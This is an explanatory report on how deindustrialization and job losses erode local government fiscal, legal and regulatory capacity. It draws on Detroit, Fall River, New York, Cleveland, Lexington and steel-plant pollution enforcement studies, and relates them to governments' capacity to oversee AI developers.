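# State capacity under rapid labor displacement: evidence from deindustrialized cities

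## What state capacity is, and how job losses reach a government's budget

State capacity is a government's ability to raise revenue, carry out its decisions and enforce its rules. Scholars mostly use the term to explain why some countries can tax, police and build while others struggle to. But a government can also lose capacity it once had. Detroit and Flint grew around cars, and Gary, Indiana, around steel. When those industries cut their workforces, the cities lost revenue while their residents needed more from them. These job losses are an example of labor displacement, which is the loss of jobs or paid tasks because an industry shrinks or machines take over the work.

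Something similar could happen with artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have begun to regulate AI developers, and they may have to do so while AI is displacing workers and reducing the tax revenue from their wages. This is still hypothetical, because AI has not yet caused large losses in total US employment. But the cities' experience is documented, and economists understand fairly well how lost jobs weaken a local government.

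### The parts of state capacity

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two ways a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power, which is close to state capacity, is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Roman emperors had a great deal of despotic power but much less infrastructural power, because subjects far from the capital were hard to reach. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a great deal of infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot execute opponents at will, but their governments can tax income at source, look up records on any resident and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

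The sociologist Mann argued that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least by historical standards. This qualification matters for any regulator of large companies.

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, the economists Besley and Persson treat the ability to govern as a stock built up through past government investment, and they divide it into fiscal and legal capacity. Fiscal capacity is the means to collect taxes, such as an income tax agency and a system for monitoring compliance. In their model, people can hide part of their income in an informal economy. If they can hide 60 percent, no government can set a tax rate above 40 percent, but investment in tax collection raises that maximum. Legal capacity consists of courts, judges and property registers, and it limits how reliably lenders can recover collateral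 when borrowers default. Better enforcement allows more lending, which raises output and leaves more to tax, so a government that invests in one kind of capacity usually has reason to invest in the other.

The model assumes that neither kind of capacity ever wears out. Besley and Persson note that they could have allowed for depreciation without changing their main results, which concern why states build capacity. For a city that is losing its industry, however, depreciation is the main issue. San Bernardino, California, which entered bankruptcy in 2012, cut its workforce by 20 percent, used up its reserves and sold assets. Meanwhile, its finance department fell behind on basic accounting records, and the city could no longer keep track of its money when it most needed to. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2013) left open whether the department was understaffed,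 incompetent or both.

Capacity also depends on legitimacy, meaning residents' acceptance that a government has the right to decide. Signs of legitimacy include compliance, trust and voting. Most people who pay a tax bill or obey a building code do so without a visit from an inspector, and if they stop, the same number of inspectors achieves less. Shared purpose also seems to help governments build capacity. Besley and Persson point out that Britain and the United States both introduced their first income taxes under the pressure of war, and they extend the argument to any public good that benefits everyone.

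### From a plant closure to a budget

A plant closure damages a government's budget in several steps, some of which take weeks and others decades. The faster steps are visible in Lexington, Nebraska, a town of about 10,000 people. In November 2025, Tyson Foods announced that it would close its beef plant there the following January, eliminating 3,212 jobs.

Dennis and Thompson (2025), in *Economic Impacts of the Tyson Beef Plant Closure in Lexington, Nebraska*, estimated the losses from the closure at 7,003 jobs across Nebraska and $530 million a year in labor income. They used an input-output model, which traces the plant's purchases and its workers' spending through the rest of the economy. At an effective state income tax rate of 4.4 percent, Nebraska loses about $23.2 million a year in income tax. Dennis and Thompson assumed that households would have spent 35 percent of the lost income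 on taxable items, so Nebraska loses another $10.2 million a year through its 5.5 percent sales tax, and Dawson County, where Lexington lies, loses $2.8 million through a local rate of 1.5 percent.

Nebraska's state government therefore bears more than nine-tenths of this loss and can spread it across the whole state. The rest falls on a county of about 24,000 people. The estimates leave out property tax. They also assume that none of the lost income is replaced, so each worker who finds another job in Nebraska makes the true loss smaller.

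After the plant closed, unemployment in the county rose from 3.4 percent in January 2026 to nearly 17 percent in February, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Lexington to buy some Tyson assets in bid to rebuild*, and taxable sales in January were more than 11 percent lower than a year earlier. The plant was open for most of that January. If the closure explains the drop in sales, households had started saving before their last paychecks arrived, but one month of data is not enough to establish this.

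In the Kansas City Fed's *Nebraska community faces uncertainty after Tyson closure*, the economist John McCoy explains that a mass layoff does more damage the larger it is relative to the local population, since laid-off workers in a big city have other employers to turn to. He estimated from earlier research on layoffs that unemployment in the affected county might reach 27 percent within three years.

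Property tax, which supplies about three-quarters of local tax revenue in the United States, responds much later. In 2009, with the country in recession and house prices almost 30 percent below their peak, revenue from state and local income taxes fell by 17 percent and from sales taxes by 7.5 percent. Property tax revenue grew by about 5 percent. Lutz, Molloy and Shan (2010), in *The Housing Crisis and State and Local Government Tax Revenue*, explain the difference with a simple identity. Revenue R equals the effective tax rate t times the market value of property V, so a change in revenue has two parts:

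ΔR = t × ΔV + Δt × V

When property values fall, property tax revenue falls automatically, but with a delay. A city taxes this year on last year's assessment, and assessors often trail the market. Many US states also cap the growth of assessments or tax bills, so after a boom, assessed values may still be catching up while prices are already falling. Officials then choose to raise the tax rate to make up for the lost revenue.

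Lutz (2008), in *The Connection Between House Price Appreciation and Property Tax Revenues*, measured both effects together and found that a 10 percent change in house prices moved property tax revenue by 4 percent after three years. Economists are less sure about falling prices. In most of their tests, Lutz and his coauthors could not rule out that price declines have no effect on revenue. But Goodman (2018), using local data that ran through the housing crash, found that a 10 percent fall in values cut revenue by 3 to 4 percent after three years.

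Even Goodman's larger estimate implies a higher tax rate for the owners who remain. If property values fall by 10 percent and revenue by only 4 percent, the effective rate rises by about 7 percent. To keep revenue level, the rate would have to rise by 11 percent, and if values halved, it would have to double. The national evidence offers little guidance on whether a council could raise rates that much, because the house-price declines that Lutz and colleagues studied averaged about 3 percent.

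Lexington's budget fits the slow pattern so far. In September 2026, eight months after the Tyson plant closed, the city council asked for 6 percent more property tax at a rate 3 percent lower, which implies that taxable values had risen by about 9 percent (Mohler 2026, *City of Lexington adopts fiscal year 2027 budget, signs annual forms*). The council may find it hard to raise the rate later. That same month, residents elsewhere in the county objected at a hearing to tax requests above the growth that Nebraska law allows (Mohler 2026, *Dawson County residents express frustration at joint public hearing*). Those requests may have nothing to do with the plant's closure, but a council that wants to make up for a shrinking tax base (the incomes, property, sales or profits it taxes) may face similar objections.

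### Costs that stay when people leave

Population changes most slowly of all because houses last for decades. Builders can add houses quickly when a city grows, but when demand drops, the existing houses become cheaper and people keep living in them. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, tested this on 321 US cities between 1970 and 2000. Among shrinking cities, each extra percentage point of population loss over a decade went with a further fall in house prices of about 1.8 points, while among growing cities each point of population growth went with a rise of only 0.23 points. In both 1980 and 1990, at least two-thirds of single-family houses in Flint and Gary were worth less than they would cost to build. Few owners rebuild such a house once it collapses, so a city keeps shrinking for decades after the original shock.

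Cheap houses also change who lives in a city. Skilled workers gain most from moving to a stronger labor market, and people with weaker ties to work fill the houses they leave. Glaeser and Gyourko found that the share of college graduates fell most in the cities that were losing people fastest. That link disappeared once they controlled for house prices, as their explanation predicts. The city government's tax base then shrinks faster than its population, and the residents who remain are more likely to need help.

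In Lexington, some former Tyson workers soon moved to Columbus, Nebraska, or Garden City, Kansas, while others waited for the school year to end. The city must still maintain its pipes after they leave. In October 2026 the city council ratified the purchase of about 420 acres of farmland from Tyson, along with wastewater facilities and sewer lines but not the plant building (Mohler, 2026, *Lexington City Council ratifies purchase of real estate from Tyson Foods*). The purchase may help the city attract another employer, but until one comes, Lexington has more infrastructure to maintain and fewer paychecks to tax. Older industrial cities have the same problem, since a water main costs about as much to maintain when half the houses along it are empty.

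Legacy costs are even harder to cut. These are the debt service, pensions and retiree health care that a government owes for past decisions, and they do not fall when revenue falls. A city with revenue of 100 and legacy costs of 25 has 75 left for services such as police, fire and parks. If revenue falls by 20, the city still owes 25 and has 55 left, so a 20 percent loss of revenue cuts services by 27 percent. In general, the percentage cut in services equals the percentage fall in revenue divided by the share of revenue left after legacy costs, here 20 divided by 0.75. The effect grows with each further fall. A second 20 percent fall takes revenue from 80 to 64 and services from 55 to 39, a cut of 29 percent.

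A national government in this position could borrow. If it issues its own currency, it could also create money to pay what it owes, at some risk of inflation. A US city cannot create dollars, so it has to get them from taxpayers, lenders or a higher government. Nearly every state must balance its operating budget, and states generally impose a similar requirement on their cities, so cities may usually borrow to build a bridge or a sewer but not to meet payroll year after year.

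These rules leave some room for delay. A council can spend its reserves, postpone repairs or pay too little into the pension fund, and the budget will balance on paper. Postponing repairs and underfunding pensions push this year's shortfall into later years, while spending reserves leaves less money for the next shortfall. Vallejo, Stockton, Detroit and San Bernardino all ran lasting deficits until their reserves were gone, according to *Municipal Bankruptcy* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. After that, a fairly small expense or drop in revenue is enough to leave a city without cash.

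### Cash, budget and service-delivery insolvency

The meaning of insolvency depends on the time horizon. The standard terms come from the International City/County Management Association, a professional body for local administrators, and *Assessing Existing Local Government Fiscal Early Warning System* (Scorsone and Pruett, 2020) gives the usual periods. A city is cash insolvent if it cannot pay the bills due in the next 30 to 60 days, and budget insolvent if its revenue cannot cover its spending over a normal budget period, often one to three years. The association also considers whether a government can meet its commitments over 10 or 20 years, including pensions and the replacement of worn-out pipes.

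Service-delivery insolvency is a government's inability to pay for the basic services its residents need for health and safety. A city can be insolvent in this sense even if its budget balances. The city in the example above pays its creditors 25, spends 55 on services and runs no deficit. If adequate policing, fire protection and sanitation cost 60, the city is service-delivery insolvent, though its bondholders might not notice because it still pays its creditors.

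Stockton filed for bankruptcy in 2012 and Detroit in 2013, both under Chapter 9, the part of US bankruptcy law that covers local governments. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *‘Service-Delivery Insolvency’ is Changing Municipal Bankruptcy*, the judges who admitted the two cities gave even more weight to the collapse of services than to the cities' unpayable debts. Judge Steven Rhodes called Detroit's condition "inhumane and intolerable".

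State capacity is hard to measure. Pennsylvania scores 2,560 municipalities every year on 15 indicators of distress, eight of which describe residents and their housing, such as the poverty rate and the share of homes that are empty. Those eight show where services are probably under strain, but not how long an ambulance takes to arrive.

### What AI oversight requires

AI oversight is the government work of testing, inspecting and regulating AI systems and their developers, and enforcing the rules. Most of it falls to national governments and US states, which have broader tax bases than any city. Still, the parts of state capacity suggest what an overseer needs, and job losses could damage each of them differently.

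- Staff who can test a system and judge a developer's evidence. An agency that lives on what remains after fixed payments is exposed to the arithmetic of the worked example, and its best people can find work elsewhere.
- Information about what developers are building and what their systems do once in use. San Bernardino's unfinished accounts suggest that record-keeping can fail early, and without much notice, when a government cuts staff.
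- Legal power to demand documents, order changes and impose penalties. A statute survives a budget cut, but the lawyers, inspectors and courts that give it force cost money.
- Independence from the companies under regulation. Mann's point about dominant groups applies here with extra force if wages shrink as a source of tax and a government comes to rely on a few very profitable firms.
- Consent, in the sense of legitimacy. Displaced workers may conclude that the government failed them and stop trusting its rules. They may also demand stricter rules for AI, which would strengthen a regulator's hand.

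Budget cuts threaten staff, information and enforcement directly. Independence and consent depend more on who pays the taxes and on how residents judge the government's response to their losses. Which of the five would fail first, and would a government that can borrow in its own currency lose any of them the way a city does?

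## City defaults and outside control, 1933 to 1978

The fastest long-term job losses in American cities came during the Great Depression. In Akron, Ohio, home of the world's four largest rubber factories, employment fell 41 percent, from 65,726 in 1929 to 38,500 in 1932. The city defaulted on its short-term notes in February 1932, according to *City Financial Emergencies*, a 1973 study by the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations. Detroit, where about two-thirds of jobs depended on cars, defaulted a year later.

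### Detroit and the Depression defaults

In 1933 Frank Murphy, Detroit's mayor, asked the House Judiciary Committee for a law that would temporarily relieve cities of their debt payments. Barnes & Thornburg's *Legal Drama in the Motor City* reprints part of his testimony. He put the city's budget at $72.2 million and its unpaid taxes at $28 million, or 36 percent. He said the next year's income would not cover schools, police, fire protection, health and welfare, even if the city paid its creditors nothing. Murphy's dollar figures give 39 percent, but his stated 36 percent is close to the Advisory Commission's finding that about 35 percent of the 1932 tax levy went uncollected in the year it was due.

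The usual delay in property tax losses gives a city no protection when owners stop paying their bills. If c is the share of tax bills that owners pay, the earlier formula for revenue becomes

R = c × t × V

Between 1930 and 1933, Detroit raised its tax rate by a third, but property values fell so far that the levy still shrank by 27 percent. The share of the levy it collected fell from 85 to 69 percent. Together, the smaller levy and lower collection rate cut the year's collections by 41 percent, from $64.7 million to $38.2 million.

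Detroit's monthly relief caseload tripled from 10,046 in 1930 to 32,127 in 1931. The city spent $13.2 million on relief that year after budgeting $400,000. It dismissed hundreds of employees and cut salaries by 10 to 20 percent, but in April 1932 the banks refused to lend more until it cut salaries again, and the city missed its payroll. From July 1932 until mid-1934 it paid its workers in scrip, paper that it promised to redeem later. Officials had nearly arranged a $20 million loan when Michigan closed all its banks on February 14, 1933, and Detroit defaulted.

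Nationally, 4,770 local governments defaulted between 1929 and 1937, including about 9 percent of incorporated cities and towns. The number in default at one time peaked at 3,251 in mid-1935. In late 1933, nearly 12 percent of cities with more than 30,000 people were in default, compared with 4 percent of smaller ones.

Creditors recovered almost everything. All 48 defaulting cities with more than 25,000 people had resumed payment by 1938, and George Hempel, a finance scholar cited by the Empire Center, estimated the final loss at about 0.5 percent of average state and local debt. Residents fared worse. Janas (2025), in *Public Goods Under Financial Distress*, followed more than 700 cities from 1924 to 1943 and found that the need to refinance old debt forced many of the cuts they made. A city at the 75th percentile of debt cut services by 3 to 7 percentage points more than one at the 25th,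 and capital spending by 15 points more, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Municipal Debt and Public Services During the Great Depression* (2025). High-debt cities also had about 4 percent more property crime in 1933, and their more educated and skilled employees were more likely to leave, which is a concern for any agency that depends on expert staff.

As prices fell after 1929, spending on services rose in real terms, eventually to about 1.3 times its earlier level in high-debt cities and 1.5 times in low-debt ones. Cities cut construction and repair the most. In high-debt cities, capital spending fell to about a fifth of its 1929 level.

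### Washington takes over relief

Murphy had been asking for federal help since before Detroit defaulted. In 1932, Time magazine reported, he brought the mayors of 26 large cities to Detroit to ask Washington to help pay for unemployment relief. In May 1933 Congress set up the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, with $500 million in grants to the states for relief. President Roosevelt was less willing to rescue the cities. When some forty mayors came to Washington that spring to ask for loans, he opposed the loans, according to Time, because demand might reach $10 billion and because local governments would have to surrender their independence.

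Outside funding for relief directly helped city budgets. Jackson, Michigan, defaulted in March 1933 even though its debt was low for its size. By 1934 it had a small surplus, after the state and federal governments assumed part of its relief costs, employers began rehiring and creditors agreed to wait.

When a city defaulted, bondholders could sue to make officials levy more taxes, but this did not help if taxpayers could not pay. States could not reduce the debts because the US Constitution forbids them to impair contracts. Cities could negotiate voluntary settlements, but a few bondholders could block these by holding out for full payment. In West Palm Beach, Florida, officials created a new tax district with the same boundaries as the city. Residents paid the district's taxes, which funded police, fire protection and garbage collection, but did not pay the city taxes set aside for bonds.

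Daniel (2026), in *Determining the Historiographical Problem of Municipal Bankruptcy*, credits the solution mainly to Hatton Sumners, the Texas congressman who chaired the committee that heard Murphy. Sumners proposed to let a federal court impose a settlement on all creditors once a large majority had accepted it. The city would keep its property, since nobody can sell a city's streets and fire stations to repay lenders. Congress passed the law in 1934, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1936. Congress revised it in 1937, and the Supreme Court upheld the new version in 1938.

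The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, lent the money for nearly all the early settlements under the law, and its appraisals determined how much bondholders would lose. Without these loans, many debtors could not have paid what they owed even after a court reduced their debts.

The Depression therefore shifted some capacity from cities to the federal government and destroyed some of it. The federal government could still borrow when cities could not, so it took over relief and financed the settlements. It did not replace the local policing, maintenance and experienced staff that indebted cities lost. The shift was also slow. Detroit paid for most of its own relief until 1933, by which time it could no longer borrow.

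### A state board in Fall River

Massachusetts had already tried outside control in Fall River. The city depended on textile mills, which were losing business to the South. It had 121 textile factories in the early 1920s and 20 by 1932. As the mills' market value fell, the city raised their assessments, which let it collect more tax without raising its tax rate much. The owners sued and won more than $1 million in refunds and settlements. Each year Fall River borrowed against the taxes it expected to collect that autumn, then collected less than it expected. The unpaid loans it carried into the next year grew from $1.5 million in 1925 to $4.6 million in 1930, when the banks stopped lending and the city defaulted.

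In February 1931 the legislature gave a three-member board control of all the city's appropriations and spending for ten years. This was an early state takeover, in which a US state replaces or overrides a city's elected officials because of the city's finances. Michigan later gave similar powers to individual officials called emergency managers.

### New York, 1975

New York repeated Fall River's borrowing on a much larger scale. According to *The Long-Term Fiscal Outlook for New York City* (1977), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the city needed state and federal intervention in 1975 to keep its finances running. GAO calculated that manufacturing employment in the city had fallen by 19 percent, or 180,300 jobs, over one decade, while it grew by about 7 percent nationally. After 1970 the city lost 468,000 jobs of all kinds.

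In fiscal 1971 New York spent $656 million more than it took in, a gap of 9.2 percent of revenue. By fiscal 1975 it had an accumulated deficit of about $3 billion and $4.5 billion in short-term loans, according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Bankruptcies, Defaults, and Other Local Government Financial Emergencies* (1985). The commission put the fiscal 1975 gap at about $1.2 billion, but the city's accounts were too confused for anyone to be sure, and Wikipedia's *1975 New York City fiscal crisis* gives estimates from $600 million to $2.2 billion.

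Standard & Poor's suspended New York City's A rating on April 2, 1975, and McMahon writes in *Gotham Nightmare* that the city's financial trouble became widely known then. The banks refused to renew loans coming due. Tabb (2025) writes in *The NYC Fiscal Crisis* that the banks had reviewed the city's debt and decided to stop buying it and to sell many of the bonds they held.

New York State responded in June by creating the Municipal Assistance Corporation, which sold bonds on the city's behalf and set aside tax revenue to repay them. Investors would not buy enough of them, so in September the state added an Emergency Financial Control Board. The board could require a plan for balancing the budget, make the city follow it, and reject most city contracts, including those with unions. The mayor and the city comptroller had seats, but state officials effectively ran it. In November the state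 barred creditors from suing over the city's short-term notes for three years, and Congress approved short-term federal loans. President Ford had said he would give his support only if the state enacted a strict fiscal program.

With creditors unable to sue, New York stopped paying its notes as they came due. The Advisory Commission counts this as a default, but other accounts do not and therefore describe Cleveland as the first major city to default since the Depression.

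The city dismissed thousands of employees, including police officers, firefighters and teachers. It also raised the subway fare from 35 to 50 cents, and in 1976 its public university began charging tuition. In 1978 the city reported a $32 million surplus under the control board's rules, but under standard accounting it still had a $712 million deficit, mainly because it was paying running costs with money meant for construction. It did not balance its budget by that standard until 1981.

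The crisis also changed bankruptcy law. Previously, a city needed the agreement of creditors holding 51 percent of the affected debt to file. New York could hardly have identified all its bondholders, let alone negotiated with them. In 1976 Congress let cities file without that agreement if negotiation had failed or was impracticable. Detroit relied on this provision in 2013.

### Cleveland, 1978

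Cleveland laid off more than 2,000 city employees at the start of the 1970s, and its population kept falling, from about 751,000 in 1970 to 574,000 in 1980. Under Mayor Ralph Perk, who governed until 1977, the city spent more than it collected and covered part of the gap with $17.8 million borrowed from water department bond funds, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *Default*. His successor, Dennis Kucinich, continued the practice. By June 1978 the city had spent about $52 million of restricted money, most of it raised for construction, on running costs. When accountants discovered this, the rating agencies downgraded the city, and it could no longer sell bonds.

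On December 15, 1978, Cleveland could not repay $15.5 million in notes, and the six local banks that held $14 million of them refused to renew. Mayor Dennis Kucinich had refused to sell the city's electric utility to a private competitor. *30 Years Since Cleveland Defaulted* (2008), by the public broadcaster Ideastream, reports that some local banks partly owned that competitor. Many accounts therefore treat the banks' refusal to renew the notes as an attempt to force the sale.

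The notes were a small part of the problem, as Cleveland also owed more than $36 million in overdue bills a year after the default. The Daily Collegian (1978) reported that, days after the default, Kucinich announced plans to lay off 3,500 workers, 35 percent of city staff, and said he would reject any state rescue that came with a control board. In February 1979 voters raised the city income tax from 1 to 1.5 percent.

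Cleveland came under outside supervision anyway. Ohio passed a law in 1979 that let the state auditor declare a fiscal emergency if a city met any of six conditions, such as a default lasting more than 30 days or a large deficit. A declaration created a state commission to supervise the city's recovery plan. The auditor declared Cleveland's emergency in January 1980, and Ohio lent the city $15 million. That November, the city, under a new mayor, sold $36.2 million of bonds to local banks, which ended the default. The commission disbanded in 1987.

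Both cities lost track of their finances before they ran out of money. A federal grant program eventually required Cleveland to undergo an audit, and the Advisory Commission thought an earlier requirement would probably have exposed the problem before the default.

### The dispute over causes

According to City Journal, critics of New York's spending point out that it rose 80 percent, or 28 percent after inflation, in the years before the crisis. They also argue that high taxes and spending drove employers away. Tabb instead traces the fiscal problem to job losses. Vital City's *What Came After ‘Drop Dead’* emphasizes federal highway and housing policies that helped people move to the suburbs, and notes that New York had 800,000 fewer residents in 1980 than in 1970.

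City Journal and Vital City give nearly the same figures for New York's job losses, somewhat under 600,000 from 1969 to the middle or late 1970s. These totals don't show whether taxes drove the jobs out or the job losses left the city with too small a tax base for its spending. New York's factories did worse than the nation's, so a national decline in manufacturing cannot be the whole explanation. But high taxes, cheaper land in the suburbs and competition from other regions would all produce that result.

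The argument that overspending caused the default is weaker for Cleveland. Spending under Perk rose by about 45 percent, but consumer prices rose by about as much between 1972 and 1977, so real spending hardly changed. Real spending per resident did grow, because the population was shrinking. In ten Ohio financial emergencies, including Cleveland's, the Advisory Commission blamed slow revenue growth more than overspending. State law limited property taxes, and revenue from the local income taxes that cities relied on fell in recessions.

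The banks' decisions explain the timing of both defaults better than they explain the deficits. Bunk makes the related argument that New York's debt in the 1970s was not at a historic high, so austerity was a choice. The city's total debt may have been higher before, but the immediate danger came from its $4.5 billion in short-term loans, which required it to keep finding willing lenders.

Many cities lost factories in the 1970s but very few defaulted, so lost industry cannot be the whole explanation. New York and Cleveland had also borrowed to cover operating costs, which left them dependent on banks that could refuse to renew the loans. A control board could stop that borrowing. Replacing the lost tax base was harder, and GAO concluded in 1977 that policies at all levels of government had generally failed to do it.

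## Steel towns and the enforcement of pollution law, 1977 to the 1990s

In September 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it would close most of its Campbell Works outside Youngstown, Ohio, eliminating about 5,000 jobs. Many other mills closed over the following decade. Deily and Gray (1989), in *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, studied 49 plants that held nearly all the capacity of the integrated steel producers, which make steel from iron ore. By 1987, 21 of the plants had closed.

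When Bethlehem Steel decided to shut its plant in Lackawanna, New York, 7,300 people lost their jobs, and the city began planning to lay off police officers and firefighters. Bethlehem's $6 million in taxes had paid for half the city's budget. U.S. Steel kept its mill in Gary open, though with fewer workers.

Steel mills were closing just as regulators had to enforce stricter air-quality standards. Steelmaking may have produced as much as 10 percent of the country's particulate pollution, so regulators could hardly ignore it, but pressure on a weak mill might give its owner another reason to close it. How regulators treated these mills is the most direct historical evidence on whether governments keep enforcing rules on an industry that is shedding jobs.

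### Fear of losing the mill

Even before the closures began, officials in steel towns worried about driving the mills away. In the early 1970s, U.S. Steel's Gary Works discharged more than 600 million gallons of water a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, along with about a ton of cyanide. Richard Hatcher had promised a local water pollution law when he ran for mayor of Gary in 1967, but six years later the city still had none. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, attributes this partly to a "tacit fear" at city hall that pressure would make the company leave.

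Greer also cites Hatcher's lack of a city council majority in his first term and the lake's currents, which carried the waste toward Chicago's water supply and away from Gary's. The city did confront U.S. Steel over air pollution, which harmed Gary's own residents, and a court upheld the city's order. Fear of the company therefore did not prevent all regulation, but it may have mattered most where a cleanup would mainly benefit people elsewhere.

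State and federal governments were no more effective against the water pollution. In 1970 Indiana's Stream Pollution Control Board ordered U.S. Steel to stop discharging untreated waste. The court that upheld Gary's air pollution order threw this one out because the board had too little evidence and had not kept a transcript of its first hearing. Federal prosecutors won a conviction in 1972, but only for discharges on one day in 1967, and the fine was $5,000. Greer, an open critic of U.S. Steel, blamed much of this on political deference. A steel company representative had always sat on the Indiana board, which supports that view, but the missing transcript looks more like a lack of basic legal capacity.

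In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson argued that a dominant employer can keep pollution off the political agenda without doing anything. He compared Gary with neighboring East Chicago. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, adopted an air pollution ordinance in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, did not adopt one until 1962. Crenson concluded that Gary's officials had anticipated the company's objections and avoided the issue. This is hard to prove because there would be no record of a threat if the company never needed to make one. Gary also had a stronger party organization, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depending on a single employer.

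Greer quotes a blunter remark from a mayor of Youngstown in the same period about the steel mills along the Mahoning River: "I don't care what kind of treatment they have." But industrial interests do not explain everything. Ohio fell behind New Jersey in controlling air pollution after the Second World War, although both states were heavily industrialized and worried about staying competitive. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) looks for the explanation in the institutions each state had inherited.

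The economic logic behind the officials' fear is simple. A regulator who counts local losses will act against a plant only if

B > C + Δp × L

B is the benefit of less pollution, C is the cost of complying, Δp is how much the action raises the chance that the plant closes, and L is what the community loses if it does. In Lackawanna, L included $6 million in taxes. An order that raised the chance of closure by 10 percentage points would have cost the city an expected $600,000 in taxes, in addition to any lost wages.

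Industrial decline raises both Δp and L. More plants are close to shutting, so a modest expense can decide whether one closes, and laid-off workers have fewer places to go. The result also depends on which level of government does the calculation. A city bears most of the loss from a closure, while a national government may keep some of the production if it moves to another plant in the country. A national government that relied on a few AI companies for revenue would be closer to Lackawanna's position.

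### What regulators did at 49 steel plants

Deily and Gray tested whether regulators behaved this way between 1977 and 1986. They used federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records of 9,316 enforcement actions. About half were inspections, emissions tests, notices of violation, penalties or orders, and the rest were less serious. US states carried out much of this work under EPA supervision.

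A simple count of actions at closed and surviving plants would mislead, because the influence may run both ways. Regulators may go easy on a plant that seems likely to close, and a company may close a plant because it expects strict enforcement. Deily and Gray therefore estimated three linked equations, for enforcement, closure and compliance. They first predicted each plant's chance of closing from its size, location, products, age of equipment and other characteristics. Then they used that prediction, instead of the actual outcome, to explain enforcement:

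ln(actions) = a + b₁ × chance of closing + b₂ × ln(plant jobs ÷ local jobs) + b₃ × local unemployment + other factors

The other factors included the plant's emissions, its compliance costs and how active regulators were elsewhere in the same US state.

Regulators took about 5 percent fewer actions for each 10-point increase in a plant's chance of closing. They also took 2.2 percent fewer for each 10 percent increase in the plant's employment relative to the local workforce. This implies about 14 percent fewer actions against a plant that employed twice as large a share of the local workforce as another. Regulators took 2.1 percent more actions for each 10 percent increase in emissions, so a plant with 10 percent more emissions and a 10 percent larger share of the local workforce faced about the same number of actions.

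Plants in counties with high unemployment faced more enforcement, the opposite of what Deily and Gray expected. When they let the effects of unemployment and likely closure interact, they found that a higher chance of closing reduced enforcement only where unemployment exceeded 7.2 percent, and that higher unemployment reduced enforcement only at plants with more than an 89 percent chance of closing. Regulators in depressed counties seem to have been generally stricter but to have made exceptions for plants on the verge of closing. Deily and Gray suggest that these counties may have been more populous or more polluted, which would make enforcement there more valuable.

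Companies were also more likely to close plants where they could expect heavy enforcement. A 10 percent increase in Deily and Gray's enforcement index raised the chance of closure by 4.3 percentage points. The effect is smaller than it sounds because the index adds up the logarithms of predicted actions over the years. For a plant with nine actions a year, a 10 percent increase in the index means a rise to about eleven, or nearly a quarter more. Small plants, coastal plants exposed to imports and plants with old equipment were also more likely to close.

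The compliance equation explained almost nothing. Only 16 of the 45 plants with usable data counted as compliant in 1981, and a plant could be counted as compliant if it agreed to a plan to cut emissions later. Deily and Gray (1991) kept only the equations for enforcement and closure when they published the study in a journal.

The exact effect sizes are very uncertain because the study covers so few plants. The enforcement equation uses 412 yearly observations, but each plant has a single predicted chance of closing for the whole period, so that variable has at most 49 different values. The predictions are also estimated from the same plants, 21 of which closed. Deily and Gray counted every enforcement action equally, although the results were similar when they used only the serious ones.

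### The 1996 follow-up

Gray and Deily (1996) returned to the subject in *Compliance and Enforcement*, using data through 1989 on 41 plants that were open in 1980. They added data on the companies that owned the plants and looked separately at inspections. The table gives their main estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. Negative estimates mean less enforcement.

| Characteristic | All actions | Inspections only | All actions, with controls for individual US states |
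| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of closing | −0.87 (0.21) | −0.94 (0.21) | 0.01 (0.23) |
| Plant's share of county labor force (log) | −0.39 (0.06) | −0.34 (0.06) | −0.24 (0.07) |
| County unemployment rate | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.05 (0.03) |
| Owner's total employment (log) | −0.34 (0.08) | −0.24 (0.08) | −0.33 (0.08) |
| Owner's profit rate | −3.21 (0.89) | −1.97 (0.90) | −1.96 (0.92) |
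| Compliance cost per ton | −0.007 (0.007) | −0.002 (0.007) | −0.005 (0.008) |

In the column for all actions, a 10-percentage-point higher chance of closing is associated with about 8 percent less enforcement, and employing a 10 percent larger share of the county's labor force is associated with almost 4 percent less. But the effect of likely closure disappears in the last column, where Gray and Deily controlled for fixed differences between US states. They argue that these controls absorb too much, because most US states had few steel plants. That is plausible, and their 1989 results were similar with and without such controls. Still, the finding about large local employers is more robust than the one about plants likely to close.

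The follow-up also isn't an independent test. It covers largely the same plants and reuses the closing probabilities from the earlier study.

Gray and Deily had more success measuring compliance this time. They estimated that an inspection in the previous two years roughly tripled a plant's odds of complying, though only about 30 of their 326 yearly observations lacked a recent inspection. Companies complied less at plants they were likely to close. If inspections increase compliance, the regulators' leniency probably exposed people living near the mills to dirtier air.

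### Paper mills and workplace safety

The closest comparison is with paper mills in Quebec. Dion, Lanoie and Laplante (1996), in *Monitoring of Pollution Regulation*, examined 46 of them from 1985 to 1991 and found nearly the reverse of the pattern in steel. Inspectors were less likely to visit mills in regions with high unemployment and more likely to visit large local employers. The unemployment result was statistically significant in most, but not all, versions of their model. The data covered only 56 inspections, about one per mill every six years.

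Dion and colleagues suggest that regulators inspect large employers because voters notice inspections, but avoid penalizing them because voters also want the jobs. Gray and Deily's study of American steel mostly counted inspections together with other enforcement actions, which could hide such a difference. But when they counted inspections alone, they still found fewer at large local employers. Dion and colleagues' explanation might fit Quebec, but it does not explain why the results differ between the two industries.

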